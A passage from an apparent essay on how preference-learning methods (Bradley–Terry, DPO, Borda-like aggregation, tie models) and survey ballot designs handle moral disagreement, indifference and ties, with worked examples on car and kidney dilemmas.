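Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that close calls produce inconsistency. They estimated each person's scores for the patients using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the contested pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were closer gave less stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation is probably circular, because the repeated pairs supplied about a fifth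 of the answers used to estimate the scores, and switching between two patients brings their estimated scores closer together.

People may also reason differently from one day to the next. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models trained on two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Imperfect training accounts for only some of the disagreement, since models of an artificial respondent who always followed a fixed rule agreed on 88.6%.

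### Indifference, conflict or noise?

Boerstler and colleagues raise the possibility that some of their inconsistent participants were indifferent. A person who scores two patients about equally can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their view. They add that the patients themselves are not indifferent, so a system that learns from people's choices still needs to know when those people are indifferent.

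Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish three other sources of inconsistency in their simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. A person's values may change during the survey and then settle. Their values may stay fixed while their answers vary, mostly when the options are close. Or the weights they put on the features may vary from one answer to the next.

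The kind of inconsistency affects how well active learning works. In active learning, a program chooses each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. In the simulations, one common version still learned faster than random questioning when the answers varied only around close calls. When the weights varied, it learned faster only if the variation was small. The respondents were artificial, so the results do not show which kind of inconsistency people have.

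An average stability score does not show whether a participant is indifferent. Someone who chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates, but may have held a firm view and changed it once. The order of the answers would distinguish these two people, but not an indifferent person from a torn one, since both might alternate. Making one patient's case slightly stronger could distinguish them, because it should settle the choice only for the indifferent person.

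Even that test has exceptions. One of the simulated decision-makers in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) counts how many features favour each patient and chooses at random if the count is tied. If the count is tied and patient A already leads on life expectancy, giving A another year of life leaves it tied. A person who followed this rule would choose inconsistently and ignore a small improvement, but might not feel any conflict.

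For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans in interviews to explain their choices in two of the contested pairs. Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while discussing it. Six expressed uncertainty, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. One chose patient A in the pair described above but "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards, which sounds much more like conflict than indifference. The sample is small, and people don't always explain their own choices accurately, but the interviews make it unlikely that inconsistency has a single cause.

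They also show that consistency can be misleading. Two participants found the same pair of patients almost perfectly balanced. One admitted to being indecisive and chose patient B, who would gain more years. The other thought the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose patient A, who had waited longer. A forced vote would record them as opponents, and if each used the same tie-breaker in every session, both would score 100% for stability.

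## How learning systems handle split votes and ties

Two interviewees found their patients almost perfectly balanced, but a training set would record their answers as one vote for each patient. What a model learns from such votes depends on its training target.

Researchers mostly use one of four training targets. They can keep the majority label, use the vote share as a soft label, discard the disputed cases and label the rest, or fit a score to each option so that higher-scoring options win more often. The table applies each target to the populations from the car survey. In the table, people without a strict preference answer by tossing a fair coin, and a case is disputed if fewer than 80% of respondents agree.

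| Population | Majority label | Soft label | After filtering | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prefer A, 50 prefer B | Tied | 0.5 | Removed | 0 |
| All 100 indifferent | A or B, by chance | About 0.5 | Removed | About 0 |
| All 100 want age ignored | A or B, by chance | About 0.5 | Removed | About 0 |
| 70 prefer A, 30 prefer B | A | 0.7 | Removed | 0.85 |
| 40 prefer A, 60 do not mind | A | About 0.7 | Removed | About 0.85 |

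Researchers calculate all four targets from the votes alone, so none can distinguish between populations that vote the same way. The targets go wrong in different ways, though.

### Labels, shares and filters

Majority labels are less harmful than they look if indifferent people are equally likely to pick A or B. Across many similar cases, about half of the labels will be A and half B, and a model that cannot tell the cases apart will settle near a probability of 0.5. But this depends heavily on the even split. If 60% of indifferent people pick A when forced to choose, A wins about 97% of surveys with 100 respondents. The soft labels for A would then average 0.6, but a model trained on the majority labels would learn to give A a probability of about 0.97.

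A soft label avoids this exaggeration, but someone still has to decide how the system uses it. If the car always takes the option with the larger share, it behaves as it would with majority labels. If it chooses A with probability 0.7, each camp in the 70:30 population gets its preferred option in proportion to its size. In the population of 40 and 60, the same car chooses B 30% of the time, although nobody prefers B.

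Soft labels from small panels are also noisy. With five annotators and a true share of 0.7, the standard deviation of the label is about 0.2. A model trained on many similar cases can average out this noise, but the data may contain no cases similar to an unusual dilemma.

Filtering seems the most cautious approach, but with small panels it lets through a lot of chance agreement. Five people who all toss coins will agree at least four to one in 37.5% of cases, and each of those cases enters the training set with a confident label. A strict filter on a large panel fixes that, but it still lets through agreement among people who habitually break ties the same way. When Bigman and Gray forced people to choose, 96.1% saved children over elderly people, which would pass even a 95% filter, but most people chose equal treatment when the survey offered it.

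Filtering also leaves the model with no examples of contested cases. When given one, it will still produce an answer by extending what it learned from the easy cases.

### What moral datasets did with disagreement

The best-known moral datasets of the early 2020s used most of these approaches. Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS in 2020 to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements, so they filtered out contested examples. Some of its longer stories came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed.

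Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used the same kind of forum but kept the disagreement. It has about 32,000 anecdotes with 625,000 verdicts, and voters could blame the writer, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The researchers trained models on the spread of verdicts and tried to separate controversy among people from the models' uncertainty. A second part has 10,000 pairs of actions, and five annotators per pair had to say which action was less ethical. Because this was a forced choice, the soft labels in that part have the weaknesses described above.

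Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements, including material from both datasets. It could classify an action as good, bad or "discretionary". The middle category is an improvement for questions about permission, since most people think eating cereal for dinner is neither good nor bad. But a single label for an action does not show whether people agreed that it was optional or were split evenly between praising and condemning it.

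Majority labels suit questions of fact better than moral ones. Kraus and Kroll (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sorting labelling tasks by how much they depend on the annotator's own beliefs. They argue that researchers should keep the disagreement over subjective questions, such as whether a remark is sexist, but add that some of it is still noise caused by tired annotators and unclear instructions.

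They also describe what can happen when researchers pursue agreement for its own sake. A team classifying violence on television wrote such detailed instructions that its annotators agreed very well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would recognise. Researchers who run moral surveys face the same temptation, since a rule such as "if unsure, save the younger person" would produce excellent agreement.

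Annotators often disagree in datasets for tuning chatbots too. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The analysis also found that training on combined labels rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether or not annotators agreed. Even so, major public datasets either use one annotator per example or publish a single combined label.

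Xu and colleagues want dataset makers to release each annotator's answers, as HelpSteer2's makers eventually did after first publishing only averages. These answers would let researchers study ties as well as disagreements. Xu and colleagues also suggest collecting ratings and other kinds of feedback, because two-way comparisons lose detail even when each annotator's answers are available.

Trained language models show a related weakness on moral questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on real dilemmas with the spread of human verdicts, and found that the models matched human verdicts well only when people largely agreed. Training on a single label per example would produce this pattern, but so could other parts of training.

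### The Bradley–Terry score

Chatbot training usually goes a step further than labels and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices into scores. If g is the gap between A's score and B's, the chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−g).

Training minimises the same loss as for a soft label, with P(A) in place of q, so the best fit has P(A) = p. Setting 1 / (1 + e^−g) equal to p gives e^−g = (1 − p)/p, and therefore

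g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An even vote gives a score gap of 0, a 70:30 vote gives 0.85, and a 90:10 vote gives 2.20. A majority label replaces the majority's vote share, p, with 1, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. The fitted gap then depends on when training stops or on whatever else limits the scores.

If the ballot allows ties but the model does not, the researcher can count each tie as half a vote for each option, so that A's share of the vote is p = a + e/2. If 20 people choose A, 20 choose B and 60 say "either", then p is 0.5 and the gap is zero, the same as if 50 people firmly preferred A and 50 firmly preferred B. Dropping the ties also gives a gap of zero here, but the two methods can give different results. With 40 votes for A and 60 ties, half-votes give a gap of 0.85, while dropping the ties gives an infinite gap because nobody chose B.

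Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a popular method that skips the separate scoring model and trains the language model on the choices directly. It has the same blind spot. *TODO* (2024), a paper that proposes an alternative, notes that the standard DPO loss cannot handle tied data at all. DPO treats a response's score as a constant, β, times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began. At the best fit, the odds of producing A over B are therefore the original odds multiplied by

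(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, a common setting, a 70:30 vote multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800 at the training optimum. Training rarely reaches that optimum, but it pushes strongly towards A whether the other 30 votes came from firm opponents or from indifferent people choosing at random. An even vote leaves the original odds unchanged, which is harmless if people don't mind which answer wins. If they are divided, the model keeps favouring whichever answer it favoured before, and if they all want age ignored, it keeps any bias about age it already had.

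The Bradley–Terry model also handles intensity badly when people differ. Suppose 90 people prefer A by 0.5 points on the model's scale, and 10 people prefer B by 10 points. The 90 choose A about 62% of the time and the 10 almost never do, so A gets 56% of the votes and the fitted gap is +0.24, in favour of A. The average of the 100 people's own gaps is −0.55, in favour of B. Someone who prefers B by 10 points can hardly vote for it more reliably than someone who prefers it by 5, so the extra strength has almost no effect on the fitted gap.

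*The Sign Estimator* finds that this problem is general and that the standard approach can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can learn the population's average score from anonymous choices. It argues that a single model for a mixed population should aim for that average, which requires some information about the annotators. Critics who doubt that one person's points are comparable with another's would reject this aim, but they would have no reason to prefer a distorted version of the average.

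### Models with a tie outcome

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than half a century ago. Rao and Kupper's version of 1967 treats a tie as a failure to notice a difference. It adds a parameter η, which is at least 1:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + ηe^−g) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + ηe^g).

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When η is 1, a tie has zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A larger η means a person needs a larger gap before choosing one option.

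Davidson's model of 1970 uses a tie parameter ν instead:

P(A) = e^(g/2) / D, P(B) = e^(−g/2) / D and P(tie) = ν / D,

where D = e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal. If we drop the ties, the odds of A over B are e^g, as in Bradley–Terry. Apart from the scale of the scores, the tie formula is the same as the small-difference model from the kidney surveys.

With 20 votes for A, 20 for B and 60 ties, the votes for A and B are equal, so g is 0 and D is 2 + ν. Matching the 60% tie rate requires ν / (2 + ν) = 0.6, so ν = 3. The model then predicts 1/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 3/5 for a tie, exactly as observed. Rao and Kupper's model fits the same votes with η = 4.

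The fit is perfect because ν is fitted to a single question. In a real dataset, the same ν applies to every pair. Suppose a survey has two questions. On one, 50 people choose A, 50 choose B and nobody chooses "either". On the other, all 100 choose "either". Both gaps are zero, so the model must predict the same tie rate for both. Half of all the answers are ties, so the best fit is ν = 2, and the model predicts 25 votes for A, 25 for B and 50 ties on each question. Its predictions are therefore the same for an evenly divided population and one that unanimously chose "either", even though the ballots recorded the difference.

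This isn't a peculiarity of even votes. For a pair with shares a, b and e, the average log-likelihood, which training tries to maximise, is

(a − b)g/2 + e ln ν − ln(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν).

The gap g is combined with the data only in the first term, where it multiplies a − b. So once ν is fixed, the fitted gap depends only on the net preference, which a forced vote with fair coins would also reveal. The table fixes ν at 3, as if it had already been estimated from a large dataset.

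| Actual A, B and tie | Fitted gap | Predicted A, B and tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 0 | 20, 20, 60 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 0 | 20, 20, 60 |
| 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 20, 20, 60 |
| 70, 30, 0 | 2.08 | 46, 6, 49 |
| 40, 0, 60 | 2.08 | 46, 6, 49 |

(The last two predictions add up to 101 because of rounding.) Adding a tie box gives Davidson's model only one more number for the whole dataset. Rao and Kupper's model uses ties somewhat differently when the votes are uneven, but it has the same problem whenever A and B get equal votes.

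One partial fix is to use more tie parameters. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model compare two items, such as cover letters, and name the features on which they differ. Not mentioning a feature counts as a third outcome, whose probability depends on the score gap and a separate constant for each feature. A car survey could give questions about gender a higher tie rate than questions about the number of lives. But two questions about gender with the same gap would still get the same tie rate, even if one divided people and the other didn't.

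A researcher can also drop the score and train a classifier to predict the three shares. The loss −a log q(A) − b log q(B) − e log q(tie) is smallest when the predictions equal the shares, so the classifier can distinguish 50, 50 and 0 from 0, 0 and 100. However, it only predicts answers about pairs, and chatbot training usually needs a score for each response on its own. People like Maria and David would also still tick the same third box.

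There is little evidence that tie labels improve reward models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses Davidson's model to add ties as a third outcome in DPO training. In its translation and summarisation tests, tied pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse but did not harm the versions with a tie outcome. This suggests that engineers need not discard ties, but it does not show that a model trained on them can identify when people are indifferent.

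*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores videos using a Bradley–Terry loss with ties. The model beats two kinds of earlier model by 11.0% and 14.7% in preference accuracy. But the training pairs described in the paper each have a preferred and a rejected video, and the combined objective in the method section has no tie term, so the gain probably comes from other parts of the design. It would be more useful to train the same model with and without tie labels, then check its predictions separately on questions that divided people and questions that people called ties.

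### A vector for each of 1.3 million people

Researchers can fit a model to each person instead of fitting one score for everybody. Noothigattu and colleagues did this using a four-step method for 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine, who had made 18,254,285 choices in total.

1. Collect each person's choices between accidents. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types.
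2. Fit a vector of 23 weights to each person. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the chance that the person chooses A depends on the score gap. They used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but uses the normal curve.
3. Average all the vectors into one.
4. In an emergency, calculate each available outcome's score with the average vector and choose the highest.

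The third step saves time, because a car cannot consult 1.3 million models in a split second. It also makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once a single vector represents society, every voting rule that meets two mild conditions accepts the highest-scoring outcome. The rule must treat the options alike and must never penalise an option for moving up in people's rankings. The 23 voters from an earlier example, for whom three methods chose three different winners, could not arise from such a model, because averaging removes the pattern of disagreement that made the methods conflict.

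Opposing weights cancel in the mean, just as opposing effects can in the Moral Machine's averages. If half of a population gives youth a weight of +2 and half gives it −2, the mean is zero, the same as for an indifferent population. If 55% give it +2 and 45% give it −2, the mean is 0.2, and the car treats a deeply divided public as if everybody leaned very slightly towards the young.

People who want age ignored fare particularly badly. Their choices imply a weight of zero for age, so Maria and David get the same number. If 60 people like David have a weight of 0 and 40 others have +2, the 60 objections lower the mean to 0.8, but the car still spares the younger person whenever nothing else differs.

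The mean can also contradict the majority, as an average effect can. If 60 people have a weight of +1.5 and 40 have −3, the mean is −0.3, and the car spares the older of two people who differ by one unit of youth. A forced vote by the same people would favour the younger person by about 56 to 44. The model assumes a fixed amount of noise, so a large weight shows only that a person answered predictably. The mean therefore can't be defended on the grounds that it counts strong preferences more. Someone who applies a simple rule without much feeling could get a larger weight than someone who cares deeply and struggles with every case.

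In tests on Moral Machine accidents, the average vector picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little if you only want the winning option. It doesn't show that the car could detect which of its decisions were contested, or that the individual models described people accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not check the models' accuracy on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million users would have chosen collectively.

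The vectors for individual users may be inaccurate, because the average user made 14 choices, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with only 10 features, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per person and 92.4% of the time with 100. Errors in individual vectors may largely cancel in an average over a million people, but they would matter a lot to anyone using the vectors to find out whether the public was split.

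### Recovering a mixture of people from their choices

If averaging hides the camps, a researcher might try to recover them from people's choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one pairwise choice per person is not enough to identify them, even with infinitely many people.

The proof uses a population in which half the people have a vector of weights w and the other half have the opposite vector, −w. For any pair of options A and B, someone with weights −w chooses A exactly as often as someone with weights w chooses B. The two groups' chances of choosing A therefore add up to one, and the vote is 50:50 on every pair. A population whose weights are all zero would produce the same votes, so no choice of questions can separate the two populations.

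Asking each person to pick one option out of three does help. Suppose a car can save only one of three people: a child, a middle-aged adult or an elderly person. Give them youth values of 1, 0 and −1, and let half of the population have a weight of +2 and half −2. By the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options, someone with +2 picks the adult with probability

1 / (e^2 + 1 + e^−2) = 0.12,

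and so does someone with −2. The totals are therefore 44% for the child, 12% for the adult and 44% for the elderly person. An indifferent population would give a third of its votes to each. The middle option reveals the split because both camps avoid it.

For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, 2012). With three or more options, one choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population, given unlimited respondents and the following assumptions.

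- Each person's score for an option is a weighted sum of known features, with the same kind of random noise as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, average squares and higher powers determine it completely.
- The features can take any values in a region around zero, so they vary continuously and in every direction.
- The weights are independent of the options that people see.

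Moral surveys often violate the third assumption, because features such as whether a pedestrian is crossing legally do not vary continuously. Chatbot data may violate the fourth, since people who write their own prompts see responses that reflect their interests. The theorem might still be a good guide in these cases, but it guarantees nothing. It also does not account for people who are torn or who refuse to let a feature count. The recovered distribution would include David's weight of zero on age but not his reason for it.

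"Ternary" can cause confusion because the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues uses it for a choice among three responses, while *TODO* uses it for a choice between two responses with a tie as the third answer. These ballots provide different information, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their version with simulated people. Two groups, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite personalities, and the other 40% had a third. Each person chose once from either two or three phrases. A program then alternated between estimating which group each person belonged to and training a language model for each group. The table shows how often the best resulting model for each group preferred the phrase the group would prefer.

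| Training method | One opposed group | The other opposed group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Ordinary DPO does barely better than chance for the opposed groups, as the theory predicts, because their votes cancel. It learns mostly from the third group. Training on choices among three options improves results for the opposed groups, but the models remain far worse than those trained with the true groups known. Recovering preferences from a practical amount of data is much harder than recovering them from unlimited data.

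Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise choices can reveal how much weight a person gives each feature if researchers collect many sufficiently varied comparisons from that person. The number needed grows with the number of features, so this is feasible for a kidney survey with three features but not for a language model with thousands.

Stronger assumptions can also replace better data. In a small simulation, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two annotators without recording who made which choice. It succeeded because the fitted model correctly described how the two annotators behaved. A researcher who does not know how many kinds of people there are, or how they choose, has no such model to start from. The result does not contradict the proof about opposite weights, because that proof allows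 any mixture.

In simulations from *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, three kinds of question had matching vote shares but needed different treatments. One called for averaging away noise, another for training separate models for different people, and the third for asking for more information. A program given only the forced votes picked the right treatment about as often as it would have by guessing.

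### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 for data that lacks relevant information, which they call hidden context, such as who the annotators were or what standard they applied. Their models predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, either as a mean and variance or as a probability for each of several score levels. A wide range can mean that the response is good by some people's standards and bad by others'.

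They also showed that an ordinary scoring model that ignores hidden context learns to rank options by Borda count, an old voting method in which an option gets one point from each voter for every other option that voter ranks below it. This happens because, if the data compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

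Direct preference optimization (DPO) inherits this property. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes DPO as choosing a model that does well in a tournament between responses, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the trained model's preferences follow the Borda count.

The Borda count can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 people rank three policies for the car as "spare the younger", then "stay on course", then "draw lots". The other 40 rank them as "stay on course", then "draw lots", then "spare the younger". Sparing the younger beats each rival by 60 to 40, for 120 wins. Staying on course gets 40 wins against sparing the younger and 100 against drawing lots, for 140. The fitted model therefore scores staying on course highest and predicts that it would beat sparing the younger about 58% of the time,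 when it gets 40%. If the researcher had left drawing lots out of the survey, the model would have scored sparing the younger higher. So the learned gap between two options partly depends on which other options are in the data.

A distribution of scores can show some of the disagreement that a single score hides. Suppose half of a population rates policy X at 9 and half rates it at 1, while everybody rates policy Y at 5 and an improved version of Y at 6. In a vote, X ties with both versions of Y, yet everybody prefers the improved version to the original. No set of single scores fits these results, because X's score would have to equal two different numbers. A wide distribution for X and narrow ones for both versions of Y fit them exactly.

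This is the small-improvement test applied to a whole population. The wide distribution rules out simple indifference between X and Y, but it doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually torn. If everyone were torn between X and either version of Y, and tossed a coin each time, the votes would be the same.

In their experiment with language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed some annotators' judgments of helpfulness with other annotators' judgments of harmlessness. Penalising responses with a wide range of scores made the scoring model less likely to favour harmful answers. This is useful for safety, because a response that scores very badly on some standard is worth avoiding. The penalty would be less suitable for a moral question on which every option divides people, since the car must still choose one.

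*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The paper argues that separate peaks in these probabilities can represent disagreement among annotators. Its main results measure how accurately the model picks the better response, and do not test whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

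Forced votes could produce such peaks by themselves. Suppose everybody would rate both A and B at 5, but they have to choose, and half vote for each. A model that rated both at exactly 5 would assign zero probability to either vote, because neither rating is higher, and its loss would be infinite. A model that rated B at 5 and split A evenly between 1 and 9 would reproduce the vote exactly. The best fit to this pair alone therefore represents an indifferent population as polarised about A, though comparisons with other options might reduce the error.

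## Ballots that record what a forced choice loses

No scoring model can recover an answer that respondents had no way to give, so researchers who want to know why a vote was even have to change the question. They can choose from several ballots that record more than a forced choice does. Most take more of the respondent's time, and many still collect identical answers from Maria, who thinks sparing either pedestrian is equally good, and David, who insists that the car ignore age.

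### A third box

The simplest change is to add a box marked "either" to the car question. The researcher can then count a, b and e instead of working out a range for them. The two populations behind the 70:30 vote now give different counts, 70, 30 and 0 in one and 40, 0 and 60 in the other. The tie-breaking share θ no longer matters because nobody has to break a tie. With 100 respondents and an e of 0.6, the margin of error on e is about 10 points.

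The extra box takes respondents almost no effort to use, but e still mixes people with very different views. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, a survey about organ donation, asked whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old or a 45-year-old with a similar prognosis. 71.5% of respondents answered "no preference", and most of the others chose the younger patient. If the survey had forced a choice and people without a preference had tossed coins, the majority label would almost certainly have been "the 30-year-old", although at most 28.5% of respondents preferred that patient.

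As with the kidney patients who differed by one drink, some of the 71.5% may think the age gap is too small to matter, and others may think age should not count at all. The paper acknowledges that a bigger gap might have produced more support for the younger patient.

A follow-up question can separate these groups by asking anyone who ticks "either" to choose the closest reason from a short list: the options are equally good, I am torn, this difference should not count, I don't know enough, or somebody else should decide. Each state needs its own entry, because people whose view is missing tend to choose one of the other options. *Scale sensitive response behavior* reports five reasons, besides ignorance, why people answer "don't know". Two are mixed feelings and neutral views for which the survey has no box. The others are failing to understand the question, being unsure what the points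 on a scale mean, and wanting to save effort.

### Do opt-outs attract people who want to save effort?

Many survey organisations leave out "no opinion" boxes mainly because respondents may tick them to save effort. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the boxes appealed most to people with the least education. They attributed this to satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer to avoid the work of finding a better one. On this view, the box loses real opinions without improving the remaining answers.

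More recent evidence is mixed. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know". That half gave no opinion 15% of the time overall, with a high of 38.5% on the federal estate tax. Everyone could skip questions, but people without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240.

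The drop in support helps to show whether the people who ticked the box had opinions. On average, 67.3% of all answers supported the policies without the box and 58.8% with it. Since 15% of answers were ticks in the box, the 8.5-point drop implies that about 57% of the people who ticked it would have said "support" if they had been forced to choose. That figure would be about 69% if they had opinions like everyone else's and were only saving effort, and 50% if they had no opinion and guessed. The result suggests a mixture, but it is imprecise. Elkjær and Wlezien also tested whether the box changed the balance among people who gave an opinion, and found an average shift of only 1 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

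The signs of guessing were clearer among people who knew little about politics. Without the box, they split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax, but with it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The views of well-informed people barely changed on most questions. People who had the box and did not use it were also more confident in their answers than people who had no box, especially about the estate tax.

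A wish to save effort seems unlikely to explain most third answers in the car surveys. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 92.6% of respondents chose equal treatment on gender, but only 17.9% chose it on the number of lives. Ticking the box took the same effort both times, so saving effort probably explains the choice of no more than 17.9% of respondents on either question.

A researcher can also ask everybody a follow-up question, which removes the incentive to pick an answer because it is quicker. People who tick "either" say why, and people who choose A or B say how much they care.

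A common compromise is to offer no opt-out box but let people skip questions. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* explains that its Spanish panel survey did this because explicit opt-outs attract people who want to save effort, while compulsory answers frustrate respondents and violate norms of voluntary participation. But if people in other online surveys skip as rarely as they did in Elkjær and Wlezien's, the results will be much like those of a forced choice. One of Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents, who had answered "don't know" and later met the same question without that box, wrote in to say that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, found conflicting evidence on whether a "don't know" box affects data quality, so researchers running a moral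 survey would do well to test their own boxes on a random half of respondents.

### Approval ballots

On an approval ballot, respondents judge separately whether it would be acceptable for the car to spare A and whether it would be acceptable for it to spare B. They can approve one option, both or neither.

For this ballot, let e be the fraction who approve both and n the fraction who approve neither. This e differs slightly from the earlier one, because someone who approves both options may still prefer one of them. A person who approves exactly one option contributes one approval, and a person who approves both contributes two. As fractions of the population,

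approvals of A + approvals of B = (1 − e − n) + 2e = 1 + e − n.

On an approval ballot, if 50 people accept only A and 50 accept only B, each option gets 50 approvals. If all 100 accept both, each gets 100. Approval totals also distinguish the two populations behind the 70:30 vote, since one gives A 70 approvals and B 30, while the other gives A 100 and B 60. A leads by 40 in both cases, so the totals still show the same net preference as a forced vote in which people who accept both options flip a fair coin.

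Approval totals give the difference between the number of people who approve both options and the number who approve neither, but not the two numbers themselves. If 50 people approve both options and 50 approve neither, each option gets 50 approvals, the same as if 50 people approved only A and 50 approved only B. If 100 people give A 70 approvals and B 60, between 30 and 60 of them approve both. At least 30 must, because there are 130 approvals, and at most 60 can, because only 60 approve B. The researcher can avoid this problem without asking respondents anything more, by keeping each person's two answers together and counting the four possible combinations.

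Even on complete approval ballots, people with different views can give the same answers. Maria approves both outcomes, and so does a person who slightly prefers A. Someone torn between the options might approve both because neither would be wrong, or approve neither because both are terrible. People also draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in different places.

David's answer depends on whether the researcher asks about outcomes or policies. He can approve both outcomes of a single crash, provided that age played no part. But he approves neither "always spare the younger" nor "always spare the older" as a policy, while Maria approves both. An approval ballot about policies therefore separates Maria from David, although a three-way ballot about the same policies might not.

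Approval ballots can record what a forced choice loses only if respondents give the approvals themselves. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) trained a model of each country's preferences on the Moral Machine data and counted each model's top choices in new dilemmas as approvals. This is a reasonable way to test voting rules, but the Moral Machine's users never said which outcomes they found acceptable. The approvals therefore cannot show whether people in a country would have tolerated the outcomes not counted as approved.

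### Asking the same question twice

A researcher who has to keep the two-way ballot can ask each person the same question twice. Suppose people with a strict preference give the same answer both times, and everybody else tosses a fair coin each time. Two coin tosses match half the time, so the fraction of people whose answers agree is

(1 − e) + e/2 = 1 − e/2.

If people are asked the same question twice, everyone in a split population gives the same answer both times, compared with about half of an indifferent one. In the 70:30 vote, agreement between the two answers is 100% if everybody has a strict preference, and 70% if 60 people have none. The researcher can estimate e, the share who are indifferent, by doubling the rate of disagreement, but this also doubles the error. With 100 respondents and 70% agreement, the estimate of e is uncertain by about 18 points either way. Asking twice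 takes twice as many questions as adding a third box for "no preference" and is much less precise.

People without a preference may also choose one answer more often than the other. If they choose A with probability θ, the agreement rate is 1 − 2θ(1 − θ)e, where e is the share of people without a preference. If θ is 0.9 and nobody has a preference, 82% of people give the same answer twice, and the fair-coin formula gives an e of 36% instead of 100%. Asking a third time can correct this if everybody without a preference has the same θ. Among people whose answers are mixed, the ratio of those who choose A twice to those who choose B twice will be θ to 1 − θ. This ratio gives θ, and the agreement rate then gives e.

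Stable habits are a bigger problem. Someone who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney, but always picks the one who has waited longer, gives the same answer each time the researcher asks. If half of an indifferent population has such a habit and the other half tosses fair coins, agreement between repeated answers is 75% and the estimate of e is only 50%. Respondents who remember their earlier answer and repeat it cause the same error.

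Ordinary noise has the opposite effect, making people with preferences look indifferent. If everybody has a strict preference but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, two answers from the same person disagree in 9.5% of cases, which looks like an e of 19%. On the contested kidney pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, people gave their own more frequent answer roughly 87% of the time. If everybody were exactly that consistent, the population would appear to be 45% indifferent even if nobody was.

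The second question is more useful if the ballot changes, offering three answers the first time and two the second. This shows directly how people who chose "either" answer when they must pick one. Some respondents will object to the second question, as Elkjær and Wlezien found.

### A majority that barely cares

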